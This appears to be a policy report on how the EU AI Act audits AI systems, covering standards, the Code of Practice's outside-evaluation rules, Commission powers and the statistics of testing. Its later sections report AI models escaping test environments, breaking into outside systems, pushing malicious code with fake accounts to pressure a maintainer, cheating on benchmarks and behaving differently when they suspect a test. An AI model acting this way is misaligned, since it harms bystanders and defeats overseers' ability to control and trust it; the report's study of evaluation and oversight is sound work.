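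But their reply covers only part of the matter. Engineers will answer technical questions better than a parliament, such as how to measure a false-alarm rate, how many faces a test needs and what lighting it should simulate. They have no special authority to decide how many innocent people guards may stop, or whether the burden may fall more heavily on some groups than on others, because those questions are about what society will accept.

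The Commission will not necessarily catch the difference when it reviews the standards. It says that it can check whether a standard followed the proper procedure and fits the Act, but may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. Its checklist says that standards should avoid interpreting the law and should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The committee will find it hard to satisfy both rules when it writes the requirements for accuracy. Setting a maximum error rate would mean interpreting the word "appropriate", while prescribing only a test would leave each provider or notified body free to choose the rate. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was how detailed the technical requirements were.

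The dispute is now about who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public can't see whom the experts work for. It based its argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The campaigners concluded that the drafting should be as open as the work of the Commission's own expert groups, with published minutes and affiliations.

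The Commission answers that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a 2025 questionnaire. This evidence is limited because the Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. "Independents" may also include consultants, and the complaint demanded that consultants disclose their clients. Until that information is public, outsiders cannot check either side's claim about industry's influence.

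Civil society has a real presence in the drafting of standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. The trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds part of this work. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, but they have to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

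These safeguards make it unfair to describe the standards as private law written behind closed doors, but they do not fully answer that criticism. The Commission concedes that organisations like ANEC still struggle with the length and cost of the work, and the measures of October 2025 gave the most delayed drafts to a small group. A formal objection comes only after a standard has taken effect, and a member state that wants to raise one has to work out the committee's reasons without its minutes.

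The Commission argues that those minutes can stay secret because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the court's reasoning about finished standards does not apply. It also argues that disclosure would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's President in April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She credited the Commission with efforts to make the process inclusive but was not satisfied with its transparency, and she noted that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards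 for AI*, 2026).

Publishing the minutes would show who argued for a particular error rate, but would leave the decision with the committee. The Commission could make the decision itself without amending the Act. It could leave the test methods to CEN and CENELEC and use common specifications to set a maximum difference in a system's error rates between groups. Notified bodies would then have a figure to test against, and the public would know which institution had chosen it.

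## Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

General-purpose models need no certificate from a notified body, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The evaluation has to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Article 55 doesn't specify who the testers should be. Recital 114 in the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a provider could read the Act as allowing it to rely on internal testing alone.

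The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific than the Act about outside evaluators. Providers can rely on it until a harmonised standard for these models exists.

### The Safety and Security chapter

Only one of the Code's three chapters deals with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to about five to 15 companies, according to the statement they published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

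A company that signs the chapter writes a framework setting out how it will manage systemic risks and how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It always assesses four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

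The company itself decides whether to release its model. An outside evaluator under the Code of Practice can only give the company evidence and, unlike a notified body, cannot keep a product off the market.

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for the tests, whoever runs them. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could. If criminals could connect the model to hacking tools, for example, the testers must do so too. Testers also need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and enough time. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

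### When a company must bring in outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model unless one of two exemptions applies. It has to consider the exemptions separately for each systemic risk, so a model might need outside tests for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the chapter's publication, or have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which the chapter takes for granted if the company built it, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

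- the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in the models' abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

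Suppose a company releases a new flagship model and, three months later, a smaller and cheaper version. The flagship outperforms everything the company has sold before, so it fails the second condition and needs outside evaluators. The small version scores lower than the flagship on every benchmark and probably needs none. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators, because they examine the most capable new models.

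The exemption has weak points. The company makes the comparison itself, and a short benchmark can miss a dangerous skill that a longer test would find. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation, although a new model that scores no higher is far behind the most capable models of late 2026. If a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one, small gains could also add up over several releases. To guard against this, the chapter calls for companies to leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

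The second exemption applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it may assess the model without outside evaluators, but must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

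Without this exemption, a shortage of evaluators could delay releases through no fault of the company. But the company sets the pay, the timing of the tests and the confidentiality terms. A company that wants to avoid outside evaluation could offer terms that few good evaluators would accept, then truthfully report that it found nobody. Companies must report their risk-management measures to the AI Office, which can ask how they conducted the search. To check this properly, the AI Office needs to know what terms the company offered as well as how long the call was open.

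If the company finds an evaluator, the evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and proper information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The chapter defines an evaluator as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and if the company does not control its conclusions. The company must give the evaluator adequate access, information, time and other resources.

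The model's provider also may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions and the model's answers without permission. Otherwise, it could train its next model to answer those questions safely, and good results would then be weak evidence of how the model handles similar questions from the public. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help meeting these requirements.

### The companies that have signed, and those that have not

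By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk, and several signatories are small or specialised firms, so it is relevant to fewer than the 21 companies that signed the whole Code.

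Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. A company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 if it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. It must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not say what makes an alternative adequate. The Commission says signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty.

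Whether a non-signatory must use outside evaluators is open to dispute. It could cite Recital 114 and argue that thorough internal testing is enough. The Commission seems to disagree. In *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, its AI Office describes external evaluators as a key element of assessing systemic risk, "as set out in Article 55(1)(b)". Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention outsiders.

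The non-signatory has the better argument on the wording alone. The Commission can answer that a company cannot adequately assess some of the world's most dangerous capabilities unless someone else checks its work. Until the Court of Justice settles the question, the firmest basis for outside evaluation is a company's voluntary promise to follow the Code.

### The plan to score evaluators

Appendix 3.5 calls for "adequately qualified" evaluators, and the company that hires them is the first to judge whether they are. The AI Office wants a way to check that judgement. At an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, it proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

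The proposal calls for evaluators who understand the particular risk and are skilled in testing models. An evaluator of biological risks, for instance, needs to know what a laboratory can do and how to draw out information that a model doesn't readily provide. The AI Office also wants evaluators to be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence, a criterion that closely follows the Code's definition of independence.

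Participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and asked for clarification of the scoring system. They also suggested criteria for financial and management independence, which are hard to score because dependence is a matter of degree. A five-person firm that earns most of its income from one AI company clearly depends on it, and a university laboratory with a single small contract probably does not, but somebody has to set a threshold between them.

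The AI Office chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating such models. Many of them could also expect to receive scores under the system, which gave them a reason to prefer criteria they already met. The AI Office replied to their points in a report in October and said its views might still change.

A scoring system would give the AI Office a consistent basis for telling a company that its evaluator was not good enough. It would be weaker than the system for notified bodies, which a member state must designate before they can certify anything. Unless the scoring system included a minimum score, a company could still hire an evaluator with a poor score and argue with the AI Office afterwards.

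The AI Office has not settled how far outside evaluation should go. In November it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether these evaluators should have public qualification tiers and who could grade them, with the AI Office as one possibility.

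### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission does not have to rely on evaluators that companies choose. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The first of these powers, under Article 91, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then risks a fine.

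Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can evaluate the model only if the information from the provider was not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. A warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, can prompt an investigation of systemic risks.

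The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out an Article 92 evaluation. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it. Providers have much less control over this evaluation than over one under the Code, because the Commission picks the evaluator and decides what to examine.

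The Commission must also adopt detailed rules for these evaluations, including how it selects and involves the experts. A similar-looking draft regulation that it published on 12 October 2026 instead covers proceedings against AI systems under the AI Office's supervision (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The status of the rules for evaluating models is less clear. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's discussion of enforcement on 23 November but doesn't mention them.

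### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

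Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them, but she did not name the recipients. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how they monitor them after release, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The last two questions test whether Appendix 3.5 works in practice, since a company could hire an excellent evaluator, restrict its access and then ignore its advice.

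By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

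By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The scientific panel had contributed some of the questions.

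The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions these requests but no evaluation under Article 92. In an open letter that month, summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims such as test results.

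If the answers prove inadequate, there is a good case for an evaluation, since that is one of the two grounds in Article 92. But a few months of questions is not in itself a sign of weakness, because the Commission needs to know what happened before it can decide what to test. Evaluating the wrong model or ability would waste its experts' time.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a legal doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission's position is fairly strong if the model is already on the market, but if it is an unreleased prototype, the company can argue that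 its duties have not yet begun.

The Code requires outside evaluation only as part of the full assessment, which a company must complete before release. Signatories must also keep assessing a model throughout its development, but these lighter tests need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, and so need not involve outsiders. A model that breaks out of its test environment may therefore do damage before any outsider has to evaluate it.

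### Testing the model and auditing the company

A company might promise in its framework to withhold any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In a model audit, an outside evaluator can test whether a new model is able to do this. In a governance audit, another examiner could check whether the company ran its own tests on time, showed the results to the people who approve releases, and withheld the model if it failed.

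Evaluating a model and auditing whether its developer followed its safety framework can lead to different conclusions. An evaluator might find nothing wrong with a model from a careless company because the model happens to be harmless. An auditor who checked only whether a company followed each step of its framework would report that it had kept its commitments, even if its tests were poor and missed a dangerous ability.

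The incidents of summer 2026 show why governance audits are needed as well. The Safety and Security chapter calls for "sandboxes", sealed computing environments that contain a model. An evaluator measuring a model's hacking ability has no particular reason to inspect the company's sandbox, but an auditor of the company's safety practices does. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks AI companies to let outsiders assess models, serious incidents and company practices.

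The Code mostly leaves companies to check those practices themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign responsibility for "risk assurance" and three other jobs in managing risk. The chapter calls for independent external validation of security measures if the company's own expertise is inadequate, but it does not require a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows its framework.

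Illinois requires audits of the company. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits apply whether or not a developer signs a code, and they take place every year even if it has released nothing new. Under the EU's Code, a signatory that releases no model more capable than its last may go a long time without outside evaluation.

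A company can release several models between annual audits, and its auditor may understand record-keeping but know very little about biology. If the auditor checks the company against promises the company wrote itself, it can pass more easily by promising less. The EU's Code limits this last problem by prescribing much of what a framework must contain. A framework must include criteria for acceptable risk, for example, though each company still sets its own.

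The Commission could obtain much of the same evidence without a new law. Under Article 91, it can ask a company who approved a release, which test results they had seen and whether anyone objected. But the company would be supplying its own records, and Commission officials would have to work out what was missing. An auditor with a right to interview staff and inspect the systems that produced the records would have a better chance of noticing omissions.

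## What testing can and cannot establish about a large model

Outside examiners can settle some claims about an AI model in an afternoon, and others they cannot settle at all with current methods. An audit report may contain both kinds side by side. From the easiest to check to the hardest, the claims are that:

1. a document exists, such as a plan for monitoring a model after release;
2. the company followed a procedure, such as running its safety tests before it approved the release;
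3. an error rate holds for a stated population, such as one false alarm per 10,000 visitors to a stadium;
4. a capability is present, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's network;
5. a capability or hidden tendency is absent, so that the model could not guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, or would never sabotage its user's work.

An auditor can check for a document by asking to see it. Checking whether a developer followed a procedure is harder, because the auditor arrives afterward and has to rely on traces such as dated logs. Verma and colleagues name poor record-keeping as a significant obstacle to auditing AI. Developers in a fast-moving industry tend to regard documenting their data as optional, and many lack an effective way to keep logs. Without logs, an auditor cannot tell whether a developer ran a test.

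The strength of an audit's findings also depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which rise as auditors rely less on what the company tells them. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and considers the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, even a finding that a company followed its procedures depends heavily on what the company chose to hand over.

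A perfect file would still leave open how the model behaves, and finding that out takes tests.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and an auditor runs n independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If they all pass, the auditor can find the highest plausible value of p by setting this probability to the usual cut-off of 5% and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

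Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. This is why a notified body needs about 30,000 tests without a false alarm to confirm that the false-alarm rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

If a system completes 3,000 tests without failing, an auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A chatbot with ten million uses a day could meet that standard and still fail almost 10,000 times a day. To show a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. If an expert took five minutes to judge each answer, the job would take 250,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

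Auditors can use software to grade the answers, but the bound must then account for the grader's mistakes. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound from 3/n to 6/n. A single failure among the n tests also raises the bound, to about 4.7/n. If the company then fixes the fault, the auditor strictly has to restart the count, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

The bound also depends on two assumptions that are hard to meet with a large model. One is that the tests are independent. An auditor who writes 100 questions and rephrases each of them 30 times has 3,000 tests, but a model that handles one version of a question will probably handle the others. The evidence is therefore closer to that from 100 tests, which cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%.

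The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. A clean result on questions in English reveals little about answers in Maltese, and even less about how the model responds to people who want it to do harm, since they choose their questions deliberately and can keep trying until something works. Use also changes over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust their models and people find new uses for them, whereas a notified body's certificate can last for years.

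In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for a rare kind of failure, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and found three cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed a batch of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as severe.

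A random sample of three million of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 2.5% chance of including even one of the four incidents. An auditor who found no incidents in that sample could have correctly reported that they occurred less than once in a million transcripts, without learning of the four break-ins. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. An auditor who first searched where a break-in was possible would have found them much sooner. But a targeted search does not produce a failure rate for ordinary use, so an auditor who wants to find such incidents and estimate that rate needs both a targeted search and a random sample.

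### Abilities that a test can miss

A single success can prove that a model has an ability. If a model breaks into a test network without help, it can break into networks of that kind, however often it fails elsewhere. A failed attempt proves much less, because the tester may have phrased the task badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped the model too early.

Standard tests limit how much computation an AI agent may spend on a task. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising this limit changed how capable the agents appeared, how difficult the tasks they solved were, and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A finding that a model cannot do a task therefore often means that it did not do it within the tester's limit, and a criminal group or a hostile state may be able to use more computation.

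The EU's Code of Practice rightly expects testers to match the tools and money of people who might misuse the model, but testers have to guess what those will be. Someone may also build a better tool for the model a month after its release.

Testing can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model fails at much easier tasks that the ability requires. For example, a model that cannot write a working program will not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, whatever tools people connect to it. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for making this kind of argument about offensive cyber abilities. The argument gets weaker as models improve, so it is hardest to make for the most capable models, which are the ones with extra duties under the AI Act.

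Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring them, can also measure something other than the skill they are named for, such as "reasoning" or "cybersecurity". If the answers were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model remembered them. A model can also cheat by finding a shortcut that does not require the skill. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities.

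Faulty tasks can distort scores in a less obvious way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some hacking exercises UK AISI used that month contained a configuration error. The instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with these instructions, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to use that network anyway. An equally skilled model that obeyed the instructions could not have solved the exercise as intended and would have looked less able, so the score would partly measure disobedience.

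An auditor who sees only the scores cannot tell how the model reached its answers. Reading a sample of the transcripts takes longer, but it is often the only way to find out. The same problem weakens the Code's benchmark-based exemption from outside evaluation.

### From the model to the product built on it

Suppose outside evaluators find that a language model scores men's and women's CVs alike, and a vendor builds a hiring tool on it. The tool cuts long CVs to a fixed length before the model reads them, so older applicants lose part of their work history. It then shows employers only the five highest-scoring candidates, so tiny differences in score decide whom the employer sees. The tool may discriminate by age even though it uses the same model the evaluators tested.

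Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) traces audits of how aircraft components work together back to the 1960s. Faults that arise at the system level need tests at that level. The paper attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to system-level failures. Boeing's updated control software had not been adequately reviewed, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.

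Comparable practice is rare in AI. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 that treated the connections between a system's parts, or between the system and its surroundings, as central to an audit. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a new method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than a third dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Davis and colleagues also cite a 2025 count of responsible-AI measures, more than 57% of which targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Their search dates from November 2024, so it misses most of the work on AI agents, and the balance may have improved since.

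Some failures of a system are unrelated to its model's abilities. Belo, a financial start-up in Argentina, lost its access to Claude without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. Testing Claude's abilities could not have predicted this. A system can also be safer than its model, for example if the vendor adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, so a bad result for a model does not necessarily mean a bad result for every product that uses it.

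No outsider has to assess the hiring tool as a whole, and an outside evaluation of the language model, however thorough, cannot substitute for that assessment.

### Testing how a model will behave

A tester can ask a model to demonstrate an ability, but asking is not a useful way to reveal a hidden tendency. To find out whether a model would sabotage its user's work, the tester has to give it an opportunity to do so and watch what it does. UK AISI considers this much harder than testing what a model can do. The institute found no sabotage of safety research in three Claude models it tested in 2025, but warned that its method might miss a model that acted only when it was confident of success.

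A model's behavior depends heavily on the situation it is tested in. In tests described in April 2026, UK AISI checked whether models would continue a sabotage attempt that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI asked readers to interpret these results cautiously, because the tests covered few kinds of misconduct and models were increasingly aware of being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This awareness undermines the ordinary assumption in product testing that a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in use.

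An accident in July 2026 produced the most detailed evidence so far. UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

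Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the case for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They replayed the worst run in a simulation so the model could not reach anyone real. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the full record of a model's earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

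After about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they then added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

This makes interviewing a model an unreliable way to audit it. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5. Even so, auditors have to test a model on long tasks to learn how it will behave in them.

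The three attacks in 25 runs also show how a small sample can miss a behavior. If the true rate was 12%, an auditor who stopped after ten runs would have had a 28% chance of seeing no attacks.

### Why the newer models' good results are hard to read

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each exercise named a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else. When models held back, the researchers read their written reasoning to see why.

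| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
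| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked outsiders in testing, but the two results mean different things. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks and held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, and mainly reasoned that one would be harmful or outside its task.

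Neither zero result proves that the true rate is zero. If a model went through each of the 100 exercises once, a clean result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% implies about 300 runs or more. With 300 clean runs, the highest compatible rate would fall to 1%, but only if repeated runs of the same exercise were independent tests.

Anthropic's newer models still did far better than Mythos 5, and a difference between 60% and nearly zero is much too large to be chance. But the reason for it is unclear. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have become better behaved, or better at noticing when someone is testing them.

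According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models holding back. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the training. The models may also have held back because they suspected a test. Both explanations could be partly true, and the researchers' evidence doesn't separate them. When they read the replays of the July incident, they found that models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack, which supports the second explanation. The newer models' stated reasons for holding back are consistent with better training, but a model that suspected a test might well give the same reasons.

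Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test is also an imperfect measure of awareness. Mythos 5 raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. The question itself may have suggested the answer, or the model may have had enough information to recognise the test without writing anything about it. In the second case, an auditor who relies on the written reasoning will underestimate the model's awareness.

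Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that concludes nobody real can get hurt may attack more readily than it would in real use, so Astra's 32% could be an overestimate. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such misconduct as important evidence. The attacks broke the instructions even within the simulation, and some models also state that they are in a simulation when they are not, as Mythos 5 did in the July incident while attacking a real person.

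An auditor should therefore weigh good and bad results differently when a model detects signs that it is being tested. Misbehavior is still a fault that somebody needs to explain, but good behavior shows only how the model acts under those conditions.

### The case for testing anyway

Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. Two Claude models could tell tests from real use when prompted to do so, but none of the four could reliably distinguish the institute's most realistic set-up from real use. This shows that evaluation awareness arises partly from unrealistic tests. But the study used older models, and newer ones are getting better at recognising tests, so testers have to keep improving their set-ups just to keep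 up.

Defenders of outside evaluation can also point out that an outside evaluator caught Mythos 5. UK AISI called the model's conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Before the incident, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's in its system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that *claude fable 5* reproduces. In AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The card did mention that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but Anthropic's tests had not shown how much the two models could differ in a long hacking task.

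The defenders are right about this. The discovery of Anthropic's fourth incident also supports them, because the company came across it while preparing records for an outsider. Outside testers bring different scenarios and suspicions, and their findings are evidence even if their methods could never have shown that a model was safe.

But the July discovery depended on conditions that testers will not want to repeat. Mythos 5 was on the real internet, and a stranger had to deal with the consequences. Scientific American quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, as calling the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought it needed purpose-built monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said more bluntly that "you just don't test without monitoring."

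UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. The change protects bystanders, but it also moves more of the testing into simulations, which the newest models are better at recognising. Close monitoring could allow some tests to stay realistic if the monitors can stop a run before the model does any damage.

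## How much access an auditor needs

A member of the public can type a question into a chatbot and read the answer, but an AI company can show an auditor much more. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every word that could come next, and the company can disclose those probabilities. It can also disclose the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the question and the answer. An auditor with a copy of the model's weights, or parameters, can run the model, retrain it and study every part of it. The company also holds training data, code and internal test reports, which can explain how the model came to behave as it does.

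| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Outputs alone | How often the system fails on the auditor's chosen inputs |
| Word probabilities | How close the model came to giving a different answer |
| Internal activations | What information the model is using, which can expose a lie or a substituted answer |
| Weights, with permission to retrain | Whether the model still has a dangerous ability that its safety training hides |
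| Training data and company records | Where a fault came from, and what the company knew about it |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to a model's outputs alone "black-box", full access to the model "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box". It calls access to data and records "outside-the-box". An auditor can have access to the model without access to the records, or the reverse. An auditor cannot tell from the weights whether a company ignored its own test results, or from the records how the model will answer a new question.

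### Whether outputs are enough

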